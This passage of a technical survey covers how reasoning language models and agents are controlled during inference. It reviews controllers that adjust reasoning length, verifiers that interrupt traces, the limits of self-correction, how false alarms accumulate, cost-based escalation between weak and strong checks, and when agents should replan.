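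Zhang and colleagues train the network by sampling several graphs per problem and reinforcing the choices in the graphs that lead to correct answers. The language model's weights don't change. A graph can represent dependencies that a sequence or a tree can't, such as a step that combines two separate lines of reasoning. But every choice in a graph gets the same credit for the result, so the network may need many examples to learn which of the 66 choices mattered.

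### Training the reasoner to control itself

De Sabbata and colleagues trained language models to reason only as much as a question requires. Their reward compares the model's chance of producing the correct answer with and without its chain of thought:

R = log π(y | z, x) − log π(y | x) − γ · l(z)

Here x is the question, y the correct answer, z the chain of thought and l(z) its length in tokens. The probabilities come from the model itself, so this method doesn't need a separate judge. If a chain raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39. If it raises the probability from 0.8 to 0.9, the gain is only 0.12. A chain of a given length can therefore be worthwhile on a hard question and wasteful on an easy one. MetaCtrl's reward doesn't measure this gain, because it compares reasoning traces only with each other and not with an immediate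 answer.

De Sabbata and colleagues set γ to 0.1, so the penalty for 14 tokens would cancel the gain of 1.39. But training compares four chains for the same question and keeps those that score above average, so a chain can be kept even if its penalty exceeds its gain. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the chains they keep and repeat the process.

The baseline for comparison was STaR, which selects reasoning chains only by whether the answer is correct. With the method, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 63.5% accuracy and 146 tokens per answer, compared with 61.9% and 215 tokens with STaR. Llama-3.2-3B also became slightly more accurate while using 23% fewer tokens.

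De Sabbata and colleagues tested whether the models had learned to adapt or just to write less by dividing the questions by whether the original model could answer them without reasoning. The trained models wrote much less on the questions it could answer, up to 50% less for Llama-3.2-3B, and the difference was larger than with STaR. This suggests some adaptation. However, immediate answers were worst on math and logic, so the hard group must have contained more of those questions. The models could have learned that math questions need more steps than common-sense questions without learning to judge individual questions.

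*From "Aha Moments" to Controllable Thinking* (Ha, Pu and colleagues, 2025) separates control from reasoning more explicitly. Its system, MERA, teaches a model to alternate between labeled reasoning segments, which work on the problem, and control segments, which evaluate that work and determine whether to continue, backtrack or stop.

To create training examples, Ha and colleagues interrupted reasoning traces at words such as "wait", had Llama-3.3-70B write the control statement, and then had the original model continue. They fine-tuned models on these traces, then trained them with a version of GRPO that applies only to the tokens in control segments. They rewarded the model for using the correct format and for how closely each control statement matched a reference, as scored by GPT-4o.

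| MERA training on a 7B model | Average accuracy on five math benchmarks | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.2% | 7,488 |
| Fine-tuning on labeled traces | 73.2% | 5,580 |
| Fine-tuning, then ordinary GRPO | 74.7% | 6,078 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO on control tokens | 76.0% | 4,680 |

On AIME 2024, control statements fell from 44 to 17 per problem, and their average length rose from 15 to 37 tokens. The model apparently made fewer but more detailed assessments.

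Part of the accuracy gain may simply come from shorter responses fitting within the token limit. The limit was 8,192 tokens on most benchmarks, and the original model averaged 6,738 on the 2023 AMC problems, so it probably hit the limit on some of them. Accuracy improved most on this benchmark, from 77.4% to 85.7%, while the average trace shrank to 3,711 tokens.

The final stage of MERA's training rewards control statements that resemble those of a larger model, but doesn't reward correct answers. MERA can therefore learn to imitate good control without learning which decisions help its own reasoning. Restricting training to control tokens doesn't fully protect the reasoning, because the same weights produce both the control and reasoning segments.

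### Effort settings in commercial models

People who use commercial models through an application programming interface (API) have fewer ways to intervene. The first version of *Meta-Reasoner* couldn't add its controller to OpenAI's o1 models because the API provided no way to break up the generation. Model developers instead provide settings for how much a model reasons. The tests of Cognitive Demand Steering, for example, ran Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high effort and GPT-5.4 at medium.

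The user picks such a setting before the model starts, so it is a form of pre-task planning. If an application uses one setting for every request, the choice doesn't depend on the question. Anthropic also offers adaptive thinking, in which the model determines whether to think before answering and for how long. The reasoner itself makes this decision, as in MERA, but users can adjust the trained policy only through broad settings.

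An orchestrator can work around a closed API by dividing the task into separate calls. Cognitive Demand Steering makes four calls per round and has the model write out its reasoning in the response, where the system can read it. A problem that runs for the maximum of 12 rounds takes about 49 calls, an overhead the paper lists as a limitation.

Its results also don't establish how much an orchestrator adds to a commercial model's own reasoning. GPT-5.4 solved 5% of the AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 when asked directly, 62% when told to reason step by step, and 70% with Cognitive Demand Steering. The much older s1-32B solved half of the 2024 problems, so GPT-5.4 was probably doing very little hidden reasoning when asked directly. The 8-point gain over step-by-step reasoning is therefore more informative than the 65-point gain over asking directly.

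### Transfer, cost and access

A controller that works with many reasoners needs to rely on information that they all provide. The table compares what each system requires.

| System | What researchers train | What control decisions use | Access needed to the reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaCtrl | A separate 4B model | The text of the trace | Pausing it and adding text |
| Meta-Reasoner | A bandit algorithm | Summaries of progress | Running it in rounds |
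| Meta-R1 | Nothing | Word counts, then the text | Forcing particular tokens |
| Chain of Mindset | Nothing | Results of earlier calls | Ordinary calls |
| AutoMR | A small network | Internal activity | Reading its internal activity |
| Rational Metareasoning | The reasoner | The reasoner's own context | Changing its weights |
| MERA | The reasoner | The reasoner's own context | Changing its weights |

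MetaCtrl provides the best evidence of transfer. Wen and colleagues tested the same controller on four reasoners that were not used in its training. With Qwen3-14B, it raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 71.0% to 74.1% and halved the number of tokens. With a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, it cut tokens by nearly as much and left accuracy almost unchanged (62.3% without the controller, 62.1% with it). The controller was trained only on mathematics, but it also shortened traces on science and programming problems without reducing accuracy. However, all of these reasoners write long traces in a similar style, so the controller might not transfer as well to a model that writes differently.

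AutoMR's network reads internal activity patterns specific to one model, so it would probably need retraining for each reasoner, but this activity can contain information that the text doesn't. The systems that change the reasoner's weights also need new training for every model, but they don't need a second model when they run.

Ha and colleagues found that MERA took 171 seconds per MATH-500 problem, compared with 763 seconds when a separate model wrote the control statements, and was 3.1 points more accurate. But a separate controller needn't be slow. On one shared GPU, MetaCtrl cut Qwen3-8B's average time per MATH-500 problem from 31.6 to 16.0 seconds, including the controller's own work. MetaCtrl's small controller writes one short line per decision, whereas the separate model in the MERA comparison wrote a full assessment each time. The controller's size and how much it writes seem to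 affect speed more than whether it is separate.

### When training rewards brevity over thought

Rewards for shorter traces can teach a model to skip reasoning it needs, as most of Aggarwal and colleagues' tests on hard tasks suggest. A separate controller limits the damage because it leaves the reasoner's weights unchanged, so a user who suspects it is cutting too much can switch it off. If the reasoner itself is retrained, the user can go back only if the developer has kept the original model.

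MetaCtrl's traces grew longer during training, which is good evidence that its default reward didn't just favor short answers. Doubling the bonus was enough to change that. The right balance between accuracy and speed also depends on the use. Losing one correct answer in twenty to halve the waiting time may be acceptable in a homework helper, but not in a program that checks drug doses.

A reward based on final answers can't distinguish sound reasoning from a lucky guess. If one trace guesses correctly in 500 tokens and another proves the same answer in 5,000, MetaCtrl's reward gives 1.5 to the guess and 1 to the proof. Over many problems, guesses that often fail will lose more reward than they gain. Training is less likely to preserve a check that catches an error once in twenty problems, because a controller that always skips it will still be right 95% of the time, well above the 80% at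 which skipping breaks even.

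## Verifiers that interrupt reasoning

MetaCtrl can change the pace of a trace, but it can't flag a wrong step. That requires a verifier, a program or model that checks a step, plan or answer against some standard. If the verifier runs while the model is still writing, the system can interrupt the trace, report the error to the model and let it continue from an earlier point.

### Kinds of verifier

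The most reliable verifiers are ordinary programs. In the game of 24, a short program can check that an expression uses each number once and equals 24. For problems with logical constraints, the verifier can call a solver such as Z3, which determines whether a set of statements can all be true at once. If a puzzle places the park north of the school and the model writes that the school is north of the park, Z3 will find the contradiction. Lean, a programming language for formal proofs, accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules. These tools can check only claims stated in an exact form, which are rare in reasoning traces.

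Process reward models (PRMs) can check reasoning written in ordinary prose. A PRM is a language model trained to score each step of a solution, usually by estimating the chance that the step is correct if the earlier ones are. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) points out that this training needs a correctness label for every step, and *Reflective Recovery* (2026) cites the cost of such supervision as a reason to look for alternatives. Another option is a judge, a language model that reads the trace and writes a score or a criticism. A judge needs no special training, but its verdicts aren't guaranteed to be correct. A person can also check the work, which is often the most trustworthy method but also the slowest.

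### Whether a model can be its own verifier

An outside verifier would be unnecessary if models could reliably find their own mistakes. Early papers on self-correction reported large gains from having a model review its answer and try again. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran this procedure with and without the answer key and showed that some of the gains depended on it. The earlier experiments had used the key to end the review as soon as the answer was correct, so a right answer could never become wrong.

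| Accuracy | First answer | After two reviews, no answer key | Reviews that end when the answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Reviewing their answers without the answer key made both models less accurate. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 was more likely to change a correct answer to a wrong one than to correct a wrong one. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, asking for a review seemed to push GPT-3.5 towards a different option. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't judge whether their own reasoning was correct. They also tested a debate between three copies of a model, which reached 83.0% on GSM8K with nine responses, while a majority vote over nine responses reached 88.2%. A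 fair test of self-correction therefore has to compare it with other methods that use the same amount of computation.

Newer models are better at correcting their own answers on some tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested models including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1 without outside feedback. One task was SAT, in which the model must find true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Finding the values can be very hard, but checking them only requires substituting them into the formula. A second pass removed about two thirds of the errors on SAT and raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6%. No model changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the problems.

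The results were much worse on the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a harder successor to BIG-Bench Hard. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75% of its answers but changed 13.25% from right to wrong, which was more than a third of those it had initially got right. Gains tended to be larger on BBEH tasks whose answers two other models rated as easier to verify. Stav and colleagues did not compare the second pass with a majority vote, so the objection about computation still applies.

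*AhaPro* (2026) cites evidence that models correct their reasoning better when told where the error is. It also notes that a model may find a better alternative but fail to adopt it. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) describes an easier test for small models, which receive the correct answer and have to find and repair their mistake. A model that fails this test is unlikely to succeed without the answer.

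Researchers now mostly debate which problems self-correction works on, rather than whether it works at all. Models can often correct their answers when those answers are easy to check, and reinforcement learning can make them better at it. On other problems, reviewing an answer may do as much harm as good.

### Checking a trace as the model writes it

*interwhen* describes a system of the same name that checks a single trace with outside verifiers. The difficulty is getting something checkable out of free-flowing text, in which a model mixes guesses, abandoned ideas and conclusions. The system does this by forking the model, which means starting a second copy from the same text. In the game of 24, it works as follows:

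1. After every 40 paragraph breaks, the program copies the trace so far.
2. A fork of the model completes a sentence about the expression it has found, using about 20 tokens. The original model keeps writing in the meantime.
3. A verifier checks the expression and returns true, false or unknown. "Unknown" means that the fork did not provide the necessary information.
4. If the result is false, the program discards everything the original model has written since the fork, adds feedback and lets the model resume from there.
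5. The system allows five such retries. If the model still fails, the system reports that it has no solution.

Suppose the numbers are 4, 7, 8 and 8 and the fork gives 4 × 8 − 8. The program finds that the 7 is missing and inserts a first-person statement that the expression doesn't work and "I" must try a different combination. The model then chooses its next attempt itself, although an agent on a longer task might need to replace its whole plan. If the expression is correct, the program ends the reasoning early.

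The checks run in parallel, so they don't delay a trace without violations unless it includes an action with lasting effects, such as changing a customer's account. The system holds such an action until its check is complete.

The system raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy in the game of 24 from 95.0% to 97.2% and used 38% fewer tokens. On questions about paths through mazes, it raised accuracy from 88.5% to 97.7% but used 33% more tokens. The researchers also replayed saved maze traces with and without the feedback. The first feedback message raised the average probability of the correct answer from 0.40 to 0.88, which is good evidence that the model used the feedback.

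### Turning written policies into code

Many tasks have written rules but no ready-made verifier. *interwhen* uses a strong language model, Claude Opus 4.7 in the tests, to translate a policy document into checking functions and list the situations in which each function applies. For example, one retail rule requires the refund for a canceled order to go back to the original payment method. Whenever the agent tries to cancel an order, the system runs a function that compares the refund method with the original payment method. Writing the verifiers for a telecom policy cost about $2.

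In a stricter version, the language model writes a formal statement of each rule in Lean, a function that checks whether the rule is followed, and a proof that the function always agrees with the statement. A person then has to compare only the formal statement with the written policy.

The main test used 114 customer-service tasks from the telecom part of τ²-bench, with Qwen3-30B as the agent.

| Source of the verifiers | Tasks completed | Tokens, relative to no verifiers |
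|---|---|---|
| No verifiers | 32.2% | 100% |
| Customer's request only | 38.7% | 112% |
| Written policy | 42.1% | 117% |
| Written policy and past traces | 71.1% | 97% |
| Written policy, past traces and customer's request | 87.7% | 97% |

The rules written in the policy account for only 10 of the 55 points gained. The researchers found further rules by examining traces from 10 training tasks. For example, the policy allowed an agent to add at most 2 GB of data to a customer's plan, but the benchmark required exactly 2 GB. For the last set of verifiers, a small model listed the actions that the customer's request called for, and the system checked that the agent had carried them out.

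Both additions give the agent information about what counts as success on the benchmark. The researchers did not report testing an unassisted agent with the corrected rules in its prompt, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from interrupting the agent and how much from better rules.

The Lean version completed 83.8% of the tasks. The full set of verifiers also improved Claude Haiku 4.5 from 47.1% to 84.3% and GPT-5.4 Mini from 71.5% to 94.7%. GPT-5.4 improved much less on a travel-booking benchmark, from 55.0% to 57.7%.

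Vague policies led the verifiers to block some harmless actions. On AgentSafetyBench, which tests whether agents avoid unsafe actions, the safety score rose from 48.8% to 72.3%, but the mistaken blocks reduced the helpfulness score from 98.2% to 89.3% on tasks that the agent could have done safely.

### What the guarantee depends on

The researchers describe the system as sound, meaning any answer it returns has satisfied the verifiers. This depends on the fork reporting the state of the trace correctly. In about 12,000 maze states, the fork gave a wrong value five times and no value 15 times. A program can read tool calls directly, and there were no errors in 14,587 calls.

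The formal rules also have to match the policy. Lean can prove that a function agrees with its formal statement, but a person has to check whether that statement means the same as the written rule. The researchers compared all 20 telecom rules with their formal statements and found no mismatches. Neither the proof nor the comparison can reveal a rule that nobody wrote down, such as the requirement for exactly 2 GB.

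When a verifier returns "unknown", the trace continues. Compliance in *interwhen* requires only that no rule evaluates to false, so a violation can go unnoticed if the fork never provides the value that would reveal it. The guarantee is therefore only that the verifiers found no violation in the information they received, which is weaker than a guarantee that the answer follows the policy.

An answer can also pass every check and still be wrong. On VERINA, a programming benchmark, the verifier checks only that the code compiles, so it can miss a program that computes the wrong result. Qwen3-30B's accuracy still rose from 56.1% to 71.6% with this verifier.

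### Checking only the answer, or searching many branches

In LLM-Modulo, which Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues proposed in 2024, verifiers check the model's answer once it is complete and return any errors, and the model tries again. *interwhen* compares this approach with checking during the reasoning, using the same verifiers and allowing each approach up to four attempts. Token use is relative to one unchecked attempt.

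| Task | Final answer only: accuracy | Final answer only: tokens | During reasoning: accuracy | During reasoning: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 99.5% | 106% | 99.5% | 69% |
| Large logic puzzles | 97.4% | 145% | 99.5% | 117% |
| Mazes | 88.8% | 100% | 97.9% | 133% |
| Map questions | 74.8% | 100% | 85.3% | 154% |
| VERINA code | 64.0% | 216% | 76.5% | 226% |

In the game of 24, a program can check the final answer completely, so checking only at the end is just as accurate and interrupting mainly saves tokens. The maze and map questions are multiple choice, so the final answer is a single letter, which gives a verifier very little to test. When the system checked only that answer, token use stayed at 100%, which means the check almost never led to a retry. The reasoning trace contains moves and directions that can be tested, so much of the advantage of interrupting on these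 tasks comes from access to the trace. For agents, timing also matters, because a final check can't undo a refund to the wrong card.

Tree of Thoughts also checks partial work, but across several branches. In the same tests, it used about 7 to 18 times as many tokens as a single trace and solved 17.2% of the standard logic puzzles, compared with 95.5% for ordinary reasoning.

Searching more branches can also lower accuracy when the ratings are unreliable. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that a search for the highest scores can select steps that the verifier overrates. If each wrong step has a 5% chance of an undeserved high score, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of ten wrong steps will get one.

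A correct step can also fail to advance the solution. A model that restates the problem has made no error, so a PRM may give it a high score. Fadeeva and colleagues trained a second model to estimate the chance that a partial solution will lead to the right answer. Their system proposes one step at a time and accepts it with probability

w = V^α · Q^α

where V is the PRM's score, Q is the second model's estimate and α sets how strongly the scores influence the choice. With α = 1, a restatement with V = 0.98 and Q = 0.3 has a 29% chance of acceptance. A more useful step with V = 0.85 and Q = 0.8 has a 68% chance. After five rejections, the system picks one of the rejected steps at random, favoring those with higher values of w. It builds several solutions this way and takes a majority vote. The random choices keep the solutions varied, which limits the damage from a bad score. Average accuracy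 was higher than with beam search, which keeps only the highest-scoring branches, or with voting alone.

### How false alarms add up

Every check is another chance to interrupt correct work. If each one wrongly rejects a correct trace with probability f, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is

1 − (1 − f)^n

If a verifier checks a reasoning trace 20 times and its errors are independent, a false-alarm rate of 2% per check interrupts 33% of correct traces, and a rate of 5% interrupts 64%. To interrupt fewer than 5% of correct traces, the rate per check would need to be below about 0.26%. Checks on the same trace are rarely independent, and fewer correct traces are interrupted if the errors tend to occur together. But a verifier that wrongly rejects a step may reject it again after every retry, until the system discards a correct solution.

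The harm also depends on how the model responds. The mathematical analysis in *interwhen* treats a trace as moving between compliant and non-compliant states. Under its assumptions, verification never lowers the chance of compliance if feedback on a real violation repairs the trace at least as often as the model would by itself, and if false alarms either never occur or do no more damage than leaving the trace alone. If false alarms are likely, the researchers suggest milder feedback that the model can ignore.

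Sadhuka and colleagues limit the false-alarm rate for the whole attempt. After each step, their method computes

M_t = p₀(s₁, …, s_t) / p₁(s₁, …, s_t)

where s₁ to s_t are the verifier's scores so far. p₀ is the likelihood of those scores in attempts that fail, and p₁ is their likelihood in attempts that succeed. If both likelihoods are exact, stopping only when M_t reaches 1/α keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at or below α, however many checks there are. For a limit of 5%, the threshold is 20. A score that is six times as common in failed attempts would not be enough to stop the work. If the next score is four times as common in failed attempts, given the first, M_t rises to 24 and the attempt ends.

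In practice, the method estimates this ratio from attempts with known results. It therefore records the highest value of M_t in each successful attempt and sets the threshold above nearly all of them. Limiting the share of successful attempts stopped by mistake to 5%, with 95% confidence, requires at least 59 successful attempts. On one dataset, ending unpromising attempts early preserved up to 90% of the agent's accuracy with 80% of the tokens. The guarantee depends on new attempts resembling the earlier ones, and it doesn't limit how many failing attempts the method misses.

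### Learning to verify

A verifier that sends a model back to an earlier point changes what the model writes next, so the new text may no longer resemble the verifier's training data. Balcan, Blum and colleagues study this problem mathematically in *Verify to Amplify* (2026). They distinguish soundness mistakes, in which a verifier accepts a wrong step, from completeness mistakes, in which it rejects a correct one.

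Suppose a verifier has to learn which of 1,024 possible sets of rules is right, and it receives the correct verdict after each trace. If it follows the majority of the sets that are still possible, each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so it makes at most 10 mistakes. A verifier that must never accept a wrong step during training has to reject a step whenever any remaining set does. In the worst case, it makes 1,023 mistakes, all of them rejections of correct steps. In the example that Balcan and colleagues use to prove this, allowing the verifier to accept one wrong step reduces the total to one mistake.

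A good verifier can make a weak model much more reliable. If each step has a 50% chance of being right, a model will complete a ten-step solution correctly about once in 1,000 attempts. With a perfect verifier and up to ten tries at each step, it will succeed 99% of the time. If every try at a step fails, the system answers "I don't know". Balcan and colleagues prove that the rate of wrong solutions depends on the verifier's soundness mistakes, while completeness mistakes lead to more abstentions. Their proof assumes that the model always has a reasonable chance of continuing a correct partial solution. This excludes dead ends, which Fadeeva and colleagues' second model is meant to detect.

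A false alarm can also lead to a missed error. In one example that Balcan and colleagues construct, a false alarm causes the model to make an error that never occurs when an expert does the checking. A verifier trained only on the expert's sessions may accept this error because its training data contains no examples of it. Training the verifier on traces shaped by its own decisions avoids the problem, because the data then includes the consequences of its false alarms.

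### When a cheap check should call a costly one

Meta-R1 uses word counts, which take almost no computation, to determine when a second model should read the trace. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) works out when such an escalation is worthwhile. In the paper's terms, a weak check is fast but fallible, and a strong check, such as inspection by an expert, is slow but trustworthy.

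Let w be the weak check's score, and suppose it is well calibrated, so that w is the chance that the response is correct. Take the cost of one strong check as the unit. If accepting a wrong response costs A and rejecting a correct one costs B, the expected costs are

accept: A(1 − w)

reject: B · w

strong check: 1

The best policy chooses the lowest of these. With A = 20 and B = 4, the system should accept a response that scores above 0.95, reject one that scores below 0.25, and otherwise call the strong check.

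A weak check, like a model's own confidence, can be well calibrated and still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. A useful check often gives scores near 0 or 1, which Kiyani and colleagues call sharpness.

Real scores may be poorly calibrated, so the algorithm adjusts the two thresholds as it runs to keep both error rates near limits set by the user. It also sends a small random share of its confident decisions to the strong check. Without these checks, it might never detect that it was confidently accepting wrong responses.

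Kiyani and colleagues tested the algorithm on small Sudoku puzzles, checking each digit as the model proposed it. The model solved 44.2% of the puzzles when every digit got the strong check, with an average of 5.32 strong checks per puzzle, and 33.6% with the weak check alone. With both error limits at 1%, the algorithm solved 43.1% with 2.87 strong checks per puzzle, 46% fewer. The savings were smaller on the hardest MATH problems, where the weak scores were less decisive. The algorithm solved 60% of those with two strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% with 2.8 when the strong check was used every time.

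These limits apply to the average decision, not to a whole trace, so false alarms can accumulate. If errors were independent, a 5% limit on wrongly rejected steps would allow at least one false rejection in 64% of correct 20-step solutions. On the Sudoku puzzles, a 5% limit on both kinds of error lowered accuracy only to 42.1%, but each puzzle took only about five weak checks.

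## When and how agents replan

When a system finds an error in a reasoning trace, it can usually delete the bad lines and continue from an earlier point. An agent on a long task may be unable to go back because it has already sent an email or used up materials. It then has to change its plan to fit the new situation. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026) call it "plan drift" when a plan becomes less useful as the agent acts and its surroundings change.

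A specific plan, such as "go two steps east and collect the wood", gives clearer guidance than a general one, such as "gather wood before dark", but it goes out of date sooner. Plans also go out of date sooner when the model has misunderstood the situation or the environment is unpredictable.

An agent can plan once at the start, before every action, at fixed intervals, or in response to an event. ReAct, a widely used scaffold, prompts the model to reason before every action.

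### What a new plan is worth

At each step, an agent can keep its old plan or write a new one. Paglieri and colleagues define the planning advantage as the expected improvement from switching:

A = E[V(c, p_new) − V(c, p_old)]

Here c is the agent's context, which includes its recent observations and actions, and V is the future reward it can expect if it follows a given plan. E averages over the new plans that the model might write. The agent should replan only if A is greater than the cost:

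C = C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise

This is the value of computation applied to plans, except that A can be negative, because the agent adopts every new plan it writes, even a worse one.

The token cost grows with the length of the plan. The latency cost comes from the delay while the model plans. It can be serious for a robot, and *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck* (2026) describes how replanning gets slower and less predictable as the record of the task grows. C_noise is the cost of instability, or changing course too often:

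C_noise = k · f · (1 − Q)

where f is how often the agent plans, Q is the average quality of its plans and k is a constant. If Q is 0.6, planning at every step has an instability cost of 0.4k, and planning at every fourth step has a cost of 0.1k. Paglieri and colleagues never calculate this cost. The formula expresses their view that frequent planning does the most harm when the plans are poor.

### Planning frequency in two games

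Paglieri and colleagues tested different replanning frequencies in two text-based environments. In Partially Observable Graph Search (POGS), the agent moves through a network of points towards a target but can see only the nearby part, so it often reaches dead ends. In Crafter, a Minecraft-like survival game, the agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters to earn up to 22 achievements. Both environments pause while the model reasons, so delays did not put the agent at a disadvantage.

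The main test used Llama-3.3-70B without extra training. In Crafter, it scored 0.343 when it never planned, 0.379 when it planned every four steps and 0.349 when it planned at every step. Planning every four steps used about 20 times as many tokens as never planning. Planning at every step used more than three times as many tokens as planning every four steps, and lost most of the gain in score.

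An intermediate frequency was also best in POGS. The researchers counted how often the agent backtracked, meaning that it returned to the point it had occupied two steps earlier. The agent that planned at every step backtracked most, which suggests that it kept changing its plan. The agent that never planned also backtracked often. Unstable plans may not be the only problem with frequent planning, because it also fills the context with text that can distract the model.

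The pattern was less clear with other models. Llama-3.1-8B got sharply worse in Crafter as it planned more. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better in POGS when it never planned, or planned about once, than when it planned often, perhaps because the game was easy for it. The best planning frequency therefore depends on the model and the task, and for some combinations it is close to zero.

### Learning when to plan

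A simple alternative to a fixed interval is to tell the model to plan only when necessary. Paglieri and colleagues tried this, found that the models usually planned either always or never, and concluded that models can't reliably interpret such an abstract instruction. To follow it, a model would have to compare its current plan with one it hasn't written yet. Models are often bad at predicting whether they will succeed at a task, so it isn't surprising that they struggle with this harder comparison.

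The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B to decide when to plan. They first had the 70B model play 1,024 games of Crafter, planning every 2 to 12 steps with 16 different planning prompts. They trained the 8B model to imitate these games, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. At each step it could write a new plan before acting or just act. For comparison, they trained another copy on the same games with the plans removed.

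| Training of the 8B model | Never plans: score | Never plans: tokens | Chooses when to plan: score | Chooses when to plan: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example games only | 0.286 | 992 | 0.343 | 1,870 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.274 | 505 | 0.210 | 10,819 |
| Example games, then reinforcement learning | 0.298 | 878 | 0.387 | 1,714 |

With both stages of training, the 8B model scored 0.387, compared with 0.379 for the untrained 70B model at its best frequency, and it wrote 85% fewer tokens. The scores are practically equal, differing by less than a fifth of one achievement if all 22 count equally. Only the 8B model had been trained on the game, so the comparison shows how many tokens training can save on a familiar task but gives little evidence of how the small model would plan elsewhere.

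Reinforcement learning without the example games made planning harmful. The model wrote over 10,000 tokens per game and scored lower than the copy that never planned. Reinforcement learning mostly strengthens behavior that a model already shows, and this model had no useful planning behavior to strengthen.

In early experiments, the researchers penalized frequent planning, invalid actions and long responses, and the agents often stopped planning altogether. In a later test, penalties for each planning token made plans rarer and shorter but barely affected the score. A trained agent may therefore have absorbed some of the strategy and need fewer written plans.

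GPT-5 mini judged that, even after training, the agent completed only 20% of its plans within 15 steps and had good reason to replace another 41%, for example because a monster had appeared. The agent neither finished the remaining 39% nor had good reason to drop them. After only the first stage of training, it completed 16% and had good reason to replace 35%.

Written plans also let a person direct the agent. With plans from a human, it made an iron pickaxe and collected a diamond, which it never managed by itself, though this took about 20 attempts.

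### Replanning when something goes wrong

Replanning after a failure is the simplest kind of triggered replanning. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) compared it with choosing each action after seeing the result of the last. The agents answered questions by calling tools that searched databases or Wikipedia. Those that planned ahead wrote a complete sequence of calls and replanned only if a call failed. Accuracy was similar in most of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, and the agents that planned ahead generally read a third to half as many tokens.

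Gemini 3 Flash did much better when it planned ahead, scoring 84.5% on one set of database questions with a full plan and 69.1% step by step. The step-by-step agent repeated a call with the same arguments on 29.3% of these questions, compared with 1.9% for the agent with a full plan. Otani and colleagues suspect that writing out all the remaining steps leads the model to reconsider its approach, while choosing only the next step makes it easy to try the same thing again. One exception was a large Qwen model, which scored 61.5% step by step and 51.7% with a full plan on sets of several Wikipedia questions.

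A full plan is riskier on websites, where the agent often can't predict the next page. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) found that a step-by-step agent recovered from deviations more often than one with a full plan. In *Plan-and-Act* (2025), a planner trained to update its plan during the task completed 53.94% of web tasks, 10.31 points more than with a fixed plan.

Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (2026), in *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, concluded that fixed plans are more consistent. They used 158 web tasks that agents without a planning stage had failed in all 25 attempts. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 5.7% of these at least once in five attempts with a fixed list of subgoals, and 9.5% when it wrote a new plan at every step. On the tasks it solved at least once, it succeeded in 53% of attempts with the fixed plan and 39% with constant replanning. Multiplying the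 two rates gives a slightly lower overall success rate for the fixed plan (3.0%) than for constant replanning (3.7%), although the difference in tasks solved at least once is only nine against 15.

A trigger that responds only to failed calls will miss some problems. *PlanBench-XL* (2026) found that 72.4% of GPT-5.4's planning failures happened after a promising start, when a tool call took the model off every path to the solution. Such a call may return a valid result, so the agent has no signal to replan. Replanning can also help when the agent discovers something useful. The agent in *WebDART* (2025) revises its plan when it finds a filter or sorting option on a page. On shopping tasks, this reduced the average number of steps from 32.9 to 18.2 and raised accuracy from 18.8% to 26.5%.

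Agents can also replan in response to surprise. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026), an agent working with a partner replans when the partner's behavior contradicts the agent's beliefs. In one setting, it replanned twice per attempt and earned a reward of 1,533. Replanning every ten steps led to 43 replans and a reward of 1,490, and letting a language model decide when to replan led to 119 replans and a reward of 1,480.

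### A light checker for a robot

A robot has to notice physical errors that produce no error message, such as failing to grip a bowl. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Loop Planning, Closed-Loop Verification*, present a system called SV-VLA that uses a small model to watch for them. A large model looks at a camera image and an instruction, then plans the next 64 movements. As the robot carries them out, the small model uses the latest image and a summary of the large model's intentions to predict what the robot should do now. The system compares this prediction a′ with the planned movement a:

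deviation = normalized |a′ − a|

The deviation lies between 0 and 1. If it is above 0.2, the system discards the rest of the plan and calls the large model again. The system uses the small model's prediction only for the comparison, and the robot never carries it out.

The researchers tested SV-VLA on three sets of simulated tasks.

| Method | Success | Calls to the large model per task | Computing time per task |
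|---|---|---|---|
| New plan every 8 movements | 96.0% | 14.5 | 15.9 s |
| New plan every 64 movements | 79.5% | 4.2 | 5.7 s |
| Plan of 64 movements with the checker | 90.9% | 6.7 | 8.8 s |

The checker recovered about two thirds of the success lost by planning further ahead, and took much less time than planning every eight movements. One check takes 0.08 seconds, compared with 1.37 seconds for one call to the large model. The paper describes a check before nearly every movement but reports only 13.3 checks per task, so the tested system probably checked less often.

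Wang and colleagues also tried the system without replanning, and success on one set of tasks fell from 83.0% to 15.5%. That drop exaggerates the value of replanning, because that version made the robot carry out the small model's own predictions. A fairer baseline is the large model's 64-movement plans without a checker. These succeeded 68.0% of the time, so by this comparison checking and replanning added 15 points.

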